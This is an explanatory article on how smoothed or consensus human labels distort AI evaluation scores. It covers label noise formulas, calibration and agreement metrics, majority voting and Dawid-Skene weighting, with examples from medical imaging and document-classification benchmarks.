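# Evaluating AI systems against smoothed human judgments

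## What is a smoothed human judgment, and why is it used as ground truth?

Evaluating an AI system usually means comparing its outputs with answers from people. Radiologists mark which scans show a fracture, annotators decide which comments are abusive, appraisers price buildings, and forecasters estimate how likely events are. Researchers often call these answers "ground truth", but they are estimates, and many are averages or compromises between several estimates. A smoothed human judgment is a label that varies less than the thing it describes, which tends to happen when judgments are averaged over people or over time. Scoring a system against such labels can penalize correct answers and reward common mistakes.

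### The true value, the label and the output

Every such evaluation involves three values. The true value is the correct answer, such as whether a bone is broken or what a building would sell for today, and usually nobody observes it. The reference label is the human-derived value that the evaluator uses in its place. The output is what the system returns. Readers of the score want to know how the output compares with the true value, but the evaluator compares it with the reference label. If the system finds a broken bone that the radiologists missed, the evaluator counts its answer as an error.

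*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses y* for the real-world answer, y for the benchmark's answer and ŷ for the model's response. "ŷ = y" and "ŷ = y*" are then separate tests, and a response can pass either one and fail the other. The paper's y* is itself an estimate, supplied by an automated web search. Annotators checked 105 of the retrieved answers and judged about 90% of them faithful to the evidence found.

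Laboratories make the same substitution. The ISO standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) defines accuracy as the closeness of a test result to the true value, with an "accepted reference value" replacing the true value in practice. That reference may come from scientific theory, a certified measurement or the joint experimental work of an expert group. Where none of those exists, laboratories use the mean of a set of measurements. Most labels in AI evaluation come from sources near the end of this list.

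*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews dental AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. Often the label is a dentist's reading of the same X-ray that the software received. The reported accuracy then measures the software's agreement with the dentist, and gives little information about disease that the X-ray does not show.

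### Why evaluators fall back on human judgment

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) observe in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that nobody would need annotators if the true value were available for every item. That value is often not known until later. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 experiment with the mammograms of 220 women, the researchers counted a case as cancer when pathology confirmed it, and as healthy only after two years of normal follow-up. Using archived scans avoids this wait, but only for patients and equipment like those in the archive.

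Another obstacle is that the true answer can be hard to obtain. A pathologist needs tissue to tell whether a jaw is diseased rather than whether it looks diseased. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite one systematic review that compared X-rays with tissue; it had seven eligible articles, all on cadavers. Some questions never have an outcome to check against. A building that nobody sells this year has no sale price for the year, and no later event settles whether a comment was abusive or which of two essays is better.

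Researchers also use smoothed judgments as ground truth partly out of habit and convenience. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Three believed some of their items were truly ambiguous but still needed a single label for the next step of their work. In machine learning, that label is usually chosen by majority vote. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that this practice assumes one right answer even where several are plausible.

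### How a label becomes smooth

Medical imaging studies smooth judgments by combining those of several readers. In *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, a 2026 test of software that detects neck fractures on CT scans, two radiologists labelled every scan independently. Where they differed, a third read the scan and the majority vote became the reference label. A subtle fracture that only one of three readers would notice is therefore labelled as no fracture. The label also omits the vote share, the fraction of readers who chose a given answer, so a doubtful case and an obvious one end up with the same label. Some panels discuss cases instead of voting. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, first alone and then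 in two panels of three that discussed their disagreements online.

Appraisers smooth their valuations over time by anchoring on their earlier ones. An appraiser who valued an office block at $10 million last year, and now sees evidence for $12 million, may settle on $11 million. Clayton, Geltner and Hamilton (2001) found this anchoring among appraisers who valued the same property in consecutive periods. Diaz and Wolverton (1998) produced it in an experiment, reported in *A Longitudinal Examination of the Appraisal Smoothing Hypothesis*.

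Averaging forecasts is itself a form of smoothing. Suppose an event has even odds beforehand, and two forecasters with independent pieces of evidence each arrive at 90%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by nine, so a person who had seen both would multiply them by 81 and say 98.8%. The average of the two forecasts is still 90%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, use a similar case to show that an average doesn't account for people knowing different things.

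An answer key, the fixed set of reference labels that comes with a benchmark, is the extreme case of smoothing over time because its labels never change. The key for SelfAware, a 2023 question set, gives China as the world's most populous country. Jiang and colleagues point out that the right answer was India by 2025. A model that answers "India" gets no credit.

### Four distortions, and what more labels can cure

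These processes leave four kinds of distortion in a label, and adding labellers helps with only one of them.

Random error varies from one label to the next. It can come from a slip of the mouse, fatigue, or an appraiser's preference for round numbers. These errors point in different directions, so they tend to cancel when the labels are averaged. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent appraisers. If one appraiser is typically off by 10%, the average of four is typically off by 5%, and the average of sixteen by 2.5%.

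Labellers can all make the same error. Harvey and colleagues note that they may misunderstand a concept or resolve an ambiguous instruction in the same way. The material being labelled can also cause shared errors. Alkhattab and Bokhary describe a simulation in which lesions confined to the spongy bone around a molar were invisible on an X-ray if they were smaller than 3 mm. A hundred dentists looking for a 2 mm lesion on that X-ray would wrongly agree that there was none.

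Compression pulls labels towards the middle, which for a probability is the base rate and not necessarily 50%. Satopää and Ungar prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts, each well calibrated, is too close to the base rate. They also show that the median tends to have the same fault. If it rains on 20% of days, for example, an average forecast of 30% should be higher. Adding another hundred forecasters of the same kind would not change the average. The proof assumes that the individual forecasters are calibrated. If they are overconfident, their average may be about right, because the overconfidence offsets the compression.

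Averaging, which is used to reduce random error, can therefore produce compression. It is appropriate when labellers differ because of noise, but not when they differ because they hold different information. Real panels differ for both reasons, and with only one label per person, we can't tell how much each contributes.

Lag is the delay between a change in the true value and the corresponding change in its label. If ten appraisers all start from last year's figure, all ten of their estimates will have this delay. Newer labels reduce lag, but extra labels made on the same date and in the same way do not.

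### Labels as measurements

Survey researchers and psychologists have long treated a person's answer as a reading from an imperfect instrument. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry this approach over to the labelling of data for machine learning. In their basic model a label is the sum of a true value and an error, and the error has three parts:

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

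Here Y is the observed label, μ is the item's true value, β is the item's difficulty, ρ is the labeller's stable tendencies, and σ is situational noise, which changes from one sitting to the next. The paper's example is a fact-checking task. The claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression is false, but its wording tempts people to answer "unverifiable", which is an effect of item difficulty. A labeller without medical knowledge who twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D shows a stable tendency. A labeller who correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but rejects the same claim at a second sitting, shows situational noise.

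Most labels are categories, such as "false", so an effect like fatigue can't be added to them directly. The model therefore treats the sum as an underlying propensity to give the correct label and uses a statistical curve to convert that propensity into a probability. For tasks where people disagree for good reasons, a second version of the model lets each labeller have their own true value.

The model's terms correspond to some of the listed distortions. Situational noise is random error, and so are labellers' tendencies when they differ and the panel is large. Item difficulty acts as shared error, which a bigger panel does not reduce. Lag and compression fit the model less well. Lag fits poorly because the true value has no date, so nothing in the model can become outdated. Compression fits poorly because errors that are independent of the true value (classical error) make labels vary more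 than the true values do, whereas smoothed labels vary less.

Chew and colleagues tried the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, and two months later they reviewed their own and one another's labels and explanations. When the researchers counted departures from the consensus as errors, items varied more than annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 for items and 0.30 for annotators on the model's log-odds scale. When they counted only labels that an annotator later rejected as senseless, annotators varied more, with standard deviations of 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. In this dataset, the choice of ground truth therefore affects whether errors appear to come mainly from the items or the annotators.

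There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The spread between annotators was measured from four people, and the consensus analysis derived its "true" label from the same people's judgments, so that label was itself a reference label. Its repeated "trials" were two ways of scoring one label, but the theory requires the same person to label the same item twice. Such data are scarce. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported repeat labeling of this kind.

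### Accuracy, calibration and agreement

Suppose a system answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 90% confidence, and four of them match the reference label. It gives the other five with 60% confidence, and two match. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the label, here 60%.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. It is usually summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of answers. In the example, the gaps are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, and the result is sensitive to that choice. The benchmark also includes a signed gap, which is average confidence minus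 accuracy. Here it is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15, which indicates overconfidence because it is positive.

The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It needs no bins, and lower scores are better. A miss at 90% adds 0.81 to the sum before averaging, while a match adds 0.01. The Brier score for the ten answers is 0.225.

If the system instead states 60% confidence for every answer, its ECE falls from 0.15 to zero because 60% of the answers match the reference label, even though the stated confidence no longer separates good answers from bad ones. The Brier score worsens slightly, to 0.24. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this weakness and contrasts ECE with the Brier score, a "proper scoring rule", which a system can minimise only by stating probabilities that match the real frequencies.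 In all of these measures, an answer counts as right if it matches the reference label.

Inter-annotator agreement, in its simplest form, is the proportion of items on which two people chose the same label. The calculation uses only their labels, not the system's output or the true values, so two labellers who share a misconception can agree perfectly. Some agreement also occurs by chance, and the statistic kappa corrects for this. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a 2025 guide for medical researchers, gives a general form that can be written as κ = (A − C) / (1 − C). Here A is the share of items on which the two people agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. If two readers agree on eight scans out of ten, and would agree on half of them by tossing fair coins, their kappa is 0.6.

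The definition of chance agreement matters a lot when one answer is rare. If two readers each flag one scan in ten as abnormal, but never the same scan, they still agree on 80% of scans. Two people flagging scans at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. With chance defined this way, the readers' kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

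## How do wrong labels change a measured accuracy?

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and gives the true answer to a share a of them, while the reference label is wrong on a share e. The evaluator records a match when the system and the label are both right. A match also occurs when both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the item and whatever the system answers, the first case has probability a(1 − e) and the second has probability (1 − a)e. Therefore:

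measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

When 10% of labels are wrong, a system with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%. Of that score, 85.5 points come from correct answers with correct labels, and 0.5 points come from wrong answers that match wrong labels. A system with a true accuracy of 99% scores 89.2%. The gap between the two systems shrinks from 4 points to 3.2 because each point of true accuracy adds only 1 − 2e = 0.8 points to the score, where e is the share of wrong labels.

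### The score ceiling

A perfect system scores 1 − e, or 90% in this example. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, derives the same relation in terms of error rates and traces it to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. Random label errors of this kind lower scores and shrink the differences between systems, but the better of two systems still has the higher expected score as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

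Wrong labels make the ranking harder to detect. Diochnos gives a bound on how many labelled examples are enough to pick a good candidate from a finite set, and the bound grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the label error rate. Compared with perfect labels, the bound is about 1.6 times as large at an error rate of 10% and four times as large at 25%.

*TamilEOT* (2026) estimates an accuracy ceiling for a set of Tamil telephone recordings, in which a system has to detect whether the speaker has finished a turn. The paper estimates from a check of 197 clips that 97.1% of the labels are right, and it warns that a score much above this "would mean agreeing with labeller error". Its best model scored 86.13%, so label errors were not what limited its score. The estimate of the ceiling rests on one listener's judgments, three of which turned out to be wrong when the clips were played again.

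If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, a perfect system scores 1 − e, however many possible answers there are. With more than two possible answers, though, a system's mistakes are less likely to match the wrong labels. On a four-option test with 10% of labels wrong and errors spread evenly over the incorrect options, a system that is right 95% of the time scores about 85.7%.

### Unequal error rates

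Labellers often miss real cases more often than they invent false ones, or the reverse. Let π be the share of items whose true answer is yes. The system has sensitivity s and specificity t, and the label has sensitivity u and specificity v. If the two still err independently once the true answer is fixed, then:

measured accuracy = π[su + (1 − s)(1 − u)] + (1 − π)[tv + (1 − t)(1 − v)]

The ceiling becomes πu + (1 − π)v, where π is the fraction of scans that are abnormal, and u and v are the fractions of abnormal and healthy scans that are labeled correctly. If 100 of 1,000 scans are abnormal, and 90% of the abnormal scans and 5% of the healthy ones are labeled abnormal, a perfect system agrees with the labels on 945 scans and scores 94.5%. Its measured sensitivity is much lower, at 67%, because 90 abnormal scans and 45 healthy ones are labeled abnormal, and the system flags only 90 of those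 135.

*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) derives a formula for this shortfall when the reference counts a patient as ill if either of two tests is positive. The shortfall is the share of the reference's positives that are false, multiplied by s + t − 1. The same formula holds for a single label. In the example, it gives 45/135 × 1, or 33 percentage points.

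Unequal error rates in the labels can also reverse a ranking, even without any shared mistakes. Suppose half of a set of scans show a fracture, and the labellers miss 30% of the fractures but never mark one that isn't there. One system finds every fracture and raises a false alarm on 10% of the healthy scans, so its true accuracy is 95%. Another finds 90% of the fractures and raises a false alarm on 2% of the healthy scans, so its true accuracy is 94%. Measured against the labels, the first scores 80% and the second 82%, because the first finds more of the fractures that the labellers missed, and each of those counts as an error.

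The same problem arises when some items are harder to label than others. Diochnos contrasts constant-rate errors with "Massart noise", in which each item has its own error rate below one half. When a system makes a mistake on an item with error rate η, the expected number of its answers marked correct falls by 1 − 2η. That is 0.9 for an easy scan with a 5% chance of a wrong label, but only 0.2 for a hard scan with a 40% chance. If two systems make the same number of mistakes, the one that makes them on harder items gets the higher expected score.

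### When the system and the label make the same mistakes

Now suppose that 10 of 100 yes-or-no items have the wrong label. A system gives the same wrong answer as the label on 6 of those 10 and is wrong on 2 of the other 90. It is wrong 8 times, so its true accuracy is 92%. It matches the label on 6 of the mislabelled items and 88 of the others, so it scores 94%. A perfect system scores 90%, and the 95% system from the first example, whose errors were independent of the label errors, scores 86%, so an evaluator who chose the highest score would pick the least accurate of the three.

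A short formula covers all these cases. If b is the share of items on which the system and the label are both wrong, then on a yes-or-no task:

measured accuracy = a − e + 2b

The score is higher than the true accuracy whenever the system repeats more than half of the labels' mistakes (b > e/2). If a system is truly 92% accurate and 10% of labels are wrong, the score can lie anywhere from 82% (no mistakes are shared) to 98% (all of the system's mistakes are also in the labels). *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates best and worst cases of this kind for the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic models. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) uses the same threshold, describing a test as tending to wrongly agree if it is more likely to be wrong than right when the reference is wrong.

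Systems and labellers are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Some items confuse everyone, and Chew and colleagues found that labellers departed from the consensus more often on ambiguous items. A system trained on the same people's labels can also learn their mistakes directly. If annotators habitually file memos under "letter", the system learns to do the same, and its wrong answers are then marked correct on the test set.

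*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) shows this happening on a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, which systems sort into 16 categories. Student annotators checked every label over about two years and judged roughly one in ten to be wrong. Many of the errors follow a pattern. For example, 84% of the "letter" pages that received a new category were memos. The benchmark's creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own criteria for deciding which labels were wrong. They describe the boundary between letters and memos as often unclear.

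The review found that 1,166 of the 40,000 pages in the test set had a wrong label and a clear correct category. A system that always chose the correct category would be marked wrong on all 1,166 and score at most 97.1%. The highest reported score is 98.8%, which a system can reach only by repeating at least 680 of those wrong labels.

Larson and Leach also found that LayoutLMv3, a model that reads both the text and the layout of a page, gave the old wrong label on 75.8% of the 1,166 pages and the corrected one on 15.7%. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies gave the old label on 56.8% and the corrected one on 34.6%. Classifiers also learned the usual label for placeholder pages, which carry only a notice that the image is not available online. Most of these pages are labeled "advertisement", and all 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels called all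 54 placeholders in the test set advertisements, including 11 that had a different label.

A comparison with models that had never trained on the benchmark suggests that these pages are not simply hard. After Larson and Leach removed every page with a wrong or doubtful label, LayoutLMv3 scored 97.2%. When they put the 1,166 pages back with corrected labels, its score fell to 94.6%, while the scores of the models that had not trained on the benchmark moved by less than one point. The correction also changed a ranking. On the original labels, LayoutLMv3 led a simpler classifier, which combines word frequencies with image features, by 94.8% to 93.1%. On the corrected test set, it trailed by 94.6% to 94.8%. After both had retrained on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 led again, by 97.5% to 97.1%, so it had fallen behind because of the labels it first learned from.

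An earlier, larger reversal is harder to interpret. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet benchmark photographs whose labels crowd workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. The ranking on the full test set barely changed, because these photographs made up only about 3% of it. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning the labellers' systematic errors, but leave the cause open.

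Their selection method may explain part of the result. They used another network, ResNet-50, to help find candidate errors, and counted a photograph as correctable when the workers preferred the label the method proposed. That favours networks that resemble ResNet-50, which rose to second place.

A system that has never seen the labellers' work can't learn their habits in this way. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests whether models can handle the time and memory demands of computer code, defends its rankings with this argument, since none of the models it compares had trained on its labels. The true accuracy of such systems may be higher than their measured accuracy. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) evaluated nine models, mostly language models without task-specific training, on original and expert-corrected labels. With the corrected labels, the ranking changed and the range of scores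 moved upward.

Speech recognition has the same problem. The reference label is a transcript, and a system's score depends on how many words it gets wrong relative to that transcript. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) used a panel of independent models to check where transcripts contradict the audio, and found 1,113 suspected errors in 745 clips from one test set. A system that has overfitted to the benchmark reproduces such errors, which improves its score but makes its output less faithful to what the speaker said. The share of transcript errors that a system repeats therefore directly measures this overfitting.

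Shared errors can also affect conclusions about who benefits from a system. *False Confidence* (2026) tests whether software that outlines the neck bones on medical images works equally well for different groups of patients. The researchers scored the same outlines on the same 76 images twice, once against expert labels and once against labels from a model that had learned partly from the same expert data as the software. The differences between groups were not statistically significant with the expert labels (p = 0.27) but were significant with the model's labels (p = 0.026), because the scores within each group varied only about a quarter as much with the model's labels.

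In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), replacing the original labels with an independent radiologist standard changed the conclusion about whether AI help makes people more accurate. Against the radiologist standard, participants were right on 78.4% of the 27 unambiguous cases without AI and 80.8% with it, which was not a significant difference. This second conclusion is also uncertain, because there were so few cases and 21 of them were in one class.

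### When the labellers disagree

The formulas so far need an error rate, so someone has to know the true values. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the majority answer's share of the vote, which is easier to observe. If three of five doctors see a finding on an X-ray, that share is 0.6. The paper models another doctor's answer as a biased coin toss that gives the majority answer with that probability.

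Under this model, the reference label is assumed to be a majority vote among people trained for the task. A new expert is assumed to pick the majority answer with probability p, equal to the majority's share of the vote, and labels on different items are assumed to be independent. The expert's expected accuracy is then p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N) on N items. With a vote share of 0.5, the expert is expected to do no better than a coin flip. With a vote share of 0.6, an expert labeling 100 items has a 98% chance of scoring at least 50%, but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of reaching 80%. With a vote share of 0.9, the chance of reaching 80% is 99%.

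Many medical studies report F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) with recall (the share of positive cases that are flagged, or sensitivity). If m is the share of items that are positive according to the majority, the model gives:

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

F1 therefore depends heavily on how common the finding is. With a vote share of 0.9, an expert can expect an F1 of 0.90 if 50% of cases are positive, 0.64 if 10% are, and 0.15 if 1% are.

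Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists had independently judged whether each X-ray showed each of nine findings, and their majority vote was the reference label. Three other radiologists had read the same X-rays. The researchers put the same yes-or-no questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1, general-purpose AI models that newer versions have since overtaken.

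Where the five labellers were unanimous, the three other radiologists averaged 95% accuracy. Their F1 was 0.89 on findings present in at least a tenth of the X-rays, and 0.71 with the rarer findings included. Where the labellers split three to two, accuracy fell to 63%, close to the predicted 60%, and F1 fell to 0.55. Results for three of the findings show how the comparison with the models changes:

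| Finding | Labellers' vote | X-rays | Accuracy: radiologists / Gemini 3 / GPT-5.1 | F1: radiologists / Gemini 3 / GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices (such as tubes) | 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 / 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.98 / 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Support devices (such as tubes) | 3–2 | 50 | 0.67 / 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.75 / 0.74 |
| Lung opacity | 5–0 | 269 | 0.96 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.89 / 0.90 |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 0.62 / 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.66 |
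| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 0.98 / 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.35 / 0.33 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 0.66 / 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.67 / 0.59 |

For support devices, the radiologists' 26-point lead in accuracy shrinks to between 5 and 7 points when the labels are uncertain, and the models score slightly higher on F1. An overall score can hide this difference. Gemini 3 trails the radiologists by only two F1 points at spotting an enlarged heart across all 500 X-rays, but by 35 points on the unanimous X-rays.

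How much the radiologists' lead shrinks depends on the metric. Averaged over the nine findings, their F1 lead over Gemini 3 falls from 23 points on unanimous X-rays to 2 on split ones, and their lead over GPT-5.1 falls from 19 to 2. In accuracy, their lead over Gemini 3 falls from 10 points to 3, but their lead over GPT-5.1 stays at 12. The F1 figures are also unreliable because rare findings have few positive cases. For example, the 35-point gap on enlarged hearts is based on about six positive X-rays.

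The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Elangovan and colleagues report that split labels can make the weaker Gemini 2.5 Pro look better than Gemini 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro does have the higher average F1 (0.59 against 0.53), but only because of a single X-ray finding, on which it scored 0.62 and Gemini 3 scored 0.05. In accuracy, Gemini 3 is about 13 points ahead even on the X-rays with split labels. Larger datasets give firmer evidence that split labels can distort comparisons. On several thousand sentence pairs sorted by people into three categories, the best and worst of four language models were 20 points apart where five labellers agreed, and 11 points apart where only three did.

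### What the coin-toss model leaves out

The model predicts agreement with the majority and has no term for the true answer. It also describes how another typical labeller would answer, and a system may answer differently. For example, a system that always predicted the majority answer would score 100%, even on X-rays where the labellers split three to two.

Richie and colleagues made a related objection in 2022, using simulations in which models reached an F1 of 67% where people reached 57%. Elangovan and colleagues reply that on 100 items with a vote share of 0.6, accuracy would fall between 50% and 70% by chance about 97% of the time. That is a fair answer for small tests, but on 1,000 items the standard error is only 1.5 points, so chance would rarely produce an accuracy of 67%.

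Five votes are also only a rough guide to what the wider profession would say. If 80% of all radiologists would report a finding, a panel of five will report it unanimously about 33% of the time and by three to two about 20%. Each group of X-rays therefore mixes clear and doubtful cases. Elangovan and colleagues allow for this by using 0.97 instead of 1 for unanimous votes. Their model does not cover labels from statistical methods other than a simple majority.

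Selecting unanimous cases also favours radiologists over models. If five radiologists agree on an X-ray, three more will probably agree with them, whether or not all eight are right. If radiologists share a blind spot, a model that avoids it will be marked wrong on these cases. Models could also be marked wrong for defining a condition differently, since they received only a one-line question about each condition, with no explanation of what counts as a support device.

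Even so, splitting scores by agreement separates two situations that an overall score combines, and agreement is some evidence that a label is right. In *TamilEOT*, labels were 99.3% accurate where the two recorded sources agreed and 93.5% accurate where they did not. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results by vote share whenever experts score poorly, along with the number of items, the number of labels per item and the share of positives in each group. For yes-or-no tasks, they advise against judging a system by its overall score alone when that score is below 80%. Their approach requires several independent labels per item, because the vote share is unknown with only one. When a third reader settles a disagreement between two others, Elangovan and colleagues treat the decision as one more opinion.

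## What does combining several judgments remove, and what does it leave?

A consensus label removes random error but not shared error, so a panel helps less when its members often make the same mistakes.

### Voting when mistakes are independent

Suppose three people label a yes-or-no item, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five people the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with seven 96.7%, so each extra pair of people improves accuracy by about half as much as the pair before it.

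Voting amplifies whatever answer people tend to give, including a wrong one. If three labellers vote independently and each is right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time. This can happen even when labellers are accurate on average, because they can be unreliable on one kind of item. A revised version of *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested seven language models as judges of whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. With one prompt, the smallest model accepted 78.6% of the wrong answers. A majority of three independent votes at that rate would accept 88% of them.

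### When labellers share mistakes

Now suppose that four-fifths of the items are easy, and each labeller is right on 95% of them. The rest are deceptive, and each labeller is right on only 20%. A single labeller is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority vote of three reaches only 81.5%, and a majority vote of five 81.1%. As the panel grows, its accuracy falls back towards 80%, because it labels almost every easy item correctly and almost every deceptive one wrongly.

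Statisticians measure this loss with an effective number of labellers. If the errors of any two labellers have correlation ρ, the average of N labels is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, five labels are worth 2.8 independent labels and a hundred are worth 4.8. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 5 here, however large N becomes. In the example with easy and deceptive items, the correlation is about 0.56, so no panel is worth more than 1.8 independent labellers. The formula describes how much an average would vary if the evaluator recruited another panel, and an average that varies very little can still be wrong.

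Zhang and Martinez applied the formula to language models. They asked each model to judge 250 answers ten times each, under three prompts, which gave 52,500 judgments. On the part of the benchmark where half the answers were correct, the correlation between repeated judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At the median correlation across all the tests, an evaluator who treated the ten ratings as independent would report a standard error about 2.7 times too small. Asking one model ten times, like asking one person ten times, averages out the randomness in the answers but none of the misconceptions behind them.

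Different people share fewer mistakes than repeated judgments from one model do, but panels of people still often disagree with each other. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), two randomly chosen dermatologists gave the same main diagnosis on 58% of 620 cases, while two separate panels of three agreed on 71%. Combining three opinions removed some of the individual variation, but a second panel would still have labeled 29% of the cases differently.

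Some cases are too hard for almost everyone. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) compares dermatologists' diagnoses on two sets of magnified skin images, one that every neural network in the study had classified correctly and one that the networks had consistently misclassified. The dermatologists did much worse on the second set. They identified none of its cases of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, so a majority vote could not have recovered those labels.

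### Weighting labellers by their error rates

A majority vote gives a careful labeller and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each labeller's error rates without needing the true answers, and weights their labels accordingly. It describes each labeller with a confusion table, which contains the probability of each label they might give for each possible true answer. For a yes-or-no task, the labeller's sensitivity and specificity determine the whole table.

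The method finds these tables with a loop called expectation–maximization (EM):

1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional true answer.
2. Compare each labeller's answers with the provisional ones to fill in that labeller's confusion table, and count how common each true answer is.
3. For each item, calculate the probability of every possible true answer from the tables and the labels.
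4. Return to step 2, using these probabilities as fractional counts, and repeat until the results stop changing.

The calculation in step 3 is a multiplication. For each possible true answer c:

P(c, given the labels) ∝ μ(c) × π₁(c, y₁) × π₂(c, y₂) × …

Here μ(c) is how common the answer c is, and π₁(c, y₁) is the probability that the first labeller gives the label y₁ when the true answer is c. Dividing by the total over all possible answers makes the probabilities add up to one.

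Suppose half the true answers are yes. Anna is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Anna says yes to an item, and the other two say no. If the true answer is yes, these labels have probability 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If the true answer is no, they have probability 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of yes is therefore 0.152 / 0.170, or about 89%, although the majority said no.

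Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the labellers err independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose Ben and Carl each appear to be 90% accurate and both say yes, while Anna, who is 80% accurate, says no. The formula gives yes a probability of 95%. But if Carl copies Ben, there are only two independent opinions, and the correct probability is 69%.

The method can also rate the most accurate labeller lowest. Suppose Anna is always right, while Ben and Carl share a misconception that leads them to the same wrong answer on 20% of items. They outvote Anna on those items, so step 1 adopts their answers as the provisional truth. Step 2 then rates them as perfect and Anna as 80% accurate, and step 3 confirms their answers, so the loop stops. Labelling more items would not help, because Ben and Carl would keep agreeing, and under the independence assumption so much agreement is strong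 evidence that they are right.

Zhang and Martinez observed a similar failure with real data. They fitted a simple model of this family, which assumes independent ratings, to the repeated judgments of their language models. In all 42 settings they tried, the fitted model underestimated the total error rate, and its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers missed the figure calculated from human labels. Adding a term for the correlation between ratings raised the coverage of these intervals to 90% on the balanced part of the benchmark.

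Other models also account for item difficulty. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faults in collections of skin images, combines 496,377 votes from 933 medical crowd workers using a model called GLAD. In GLAD, the probability of a correct vote depends on the worker's ability multiplied by a term for how easy the item is. The model estimates that 8.4% of the benchmark's decisions about whether an image was mislabelled are wrong. In its standard form, though, GLAD assumes that competent workers are right only about half the time on a very hard item. It cannot represent an item that misleads most of them, so an error estimate of this kind can miss the mistakes they share.

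### Settling disagreements by discussion

Labellers can discuss the items they disagree on instead of having their votes counted. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured what discussion adds when grading diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists first worked alone, grading photographs of the eye on a five-point scale. They then discussed every image they had graded differently until they reached a consensus.

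The consensus grading classed 210 of 1,813 images as moderate disease or worse. Working alone, the specialists had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of these, and their majority vote found 88.1%. The other 25 were identified only through discussion, and the majority had graded 22 of them as having no retinopathy. Across all grades, discussion raised the severity grade of 97 images and lowered it for 16, so the mistakes in the majority vote had not cancelled out and were more often towards missing disease.

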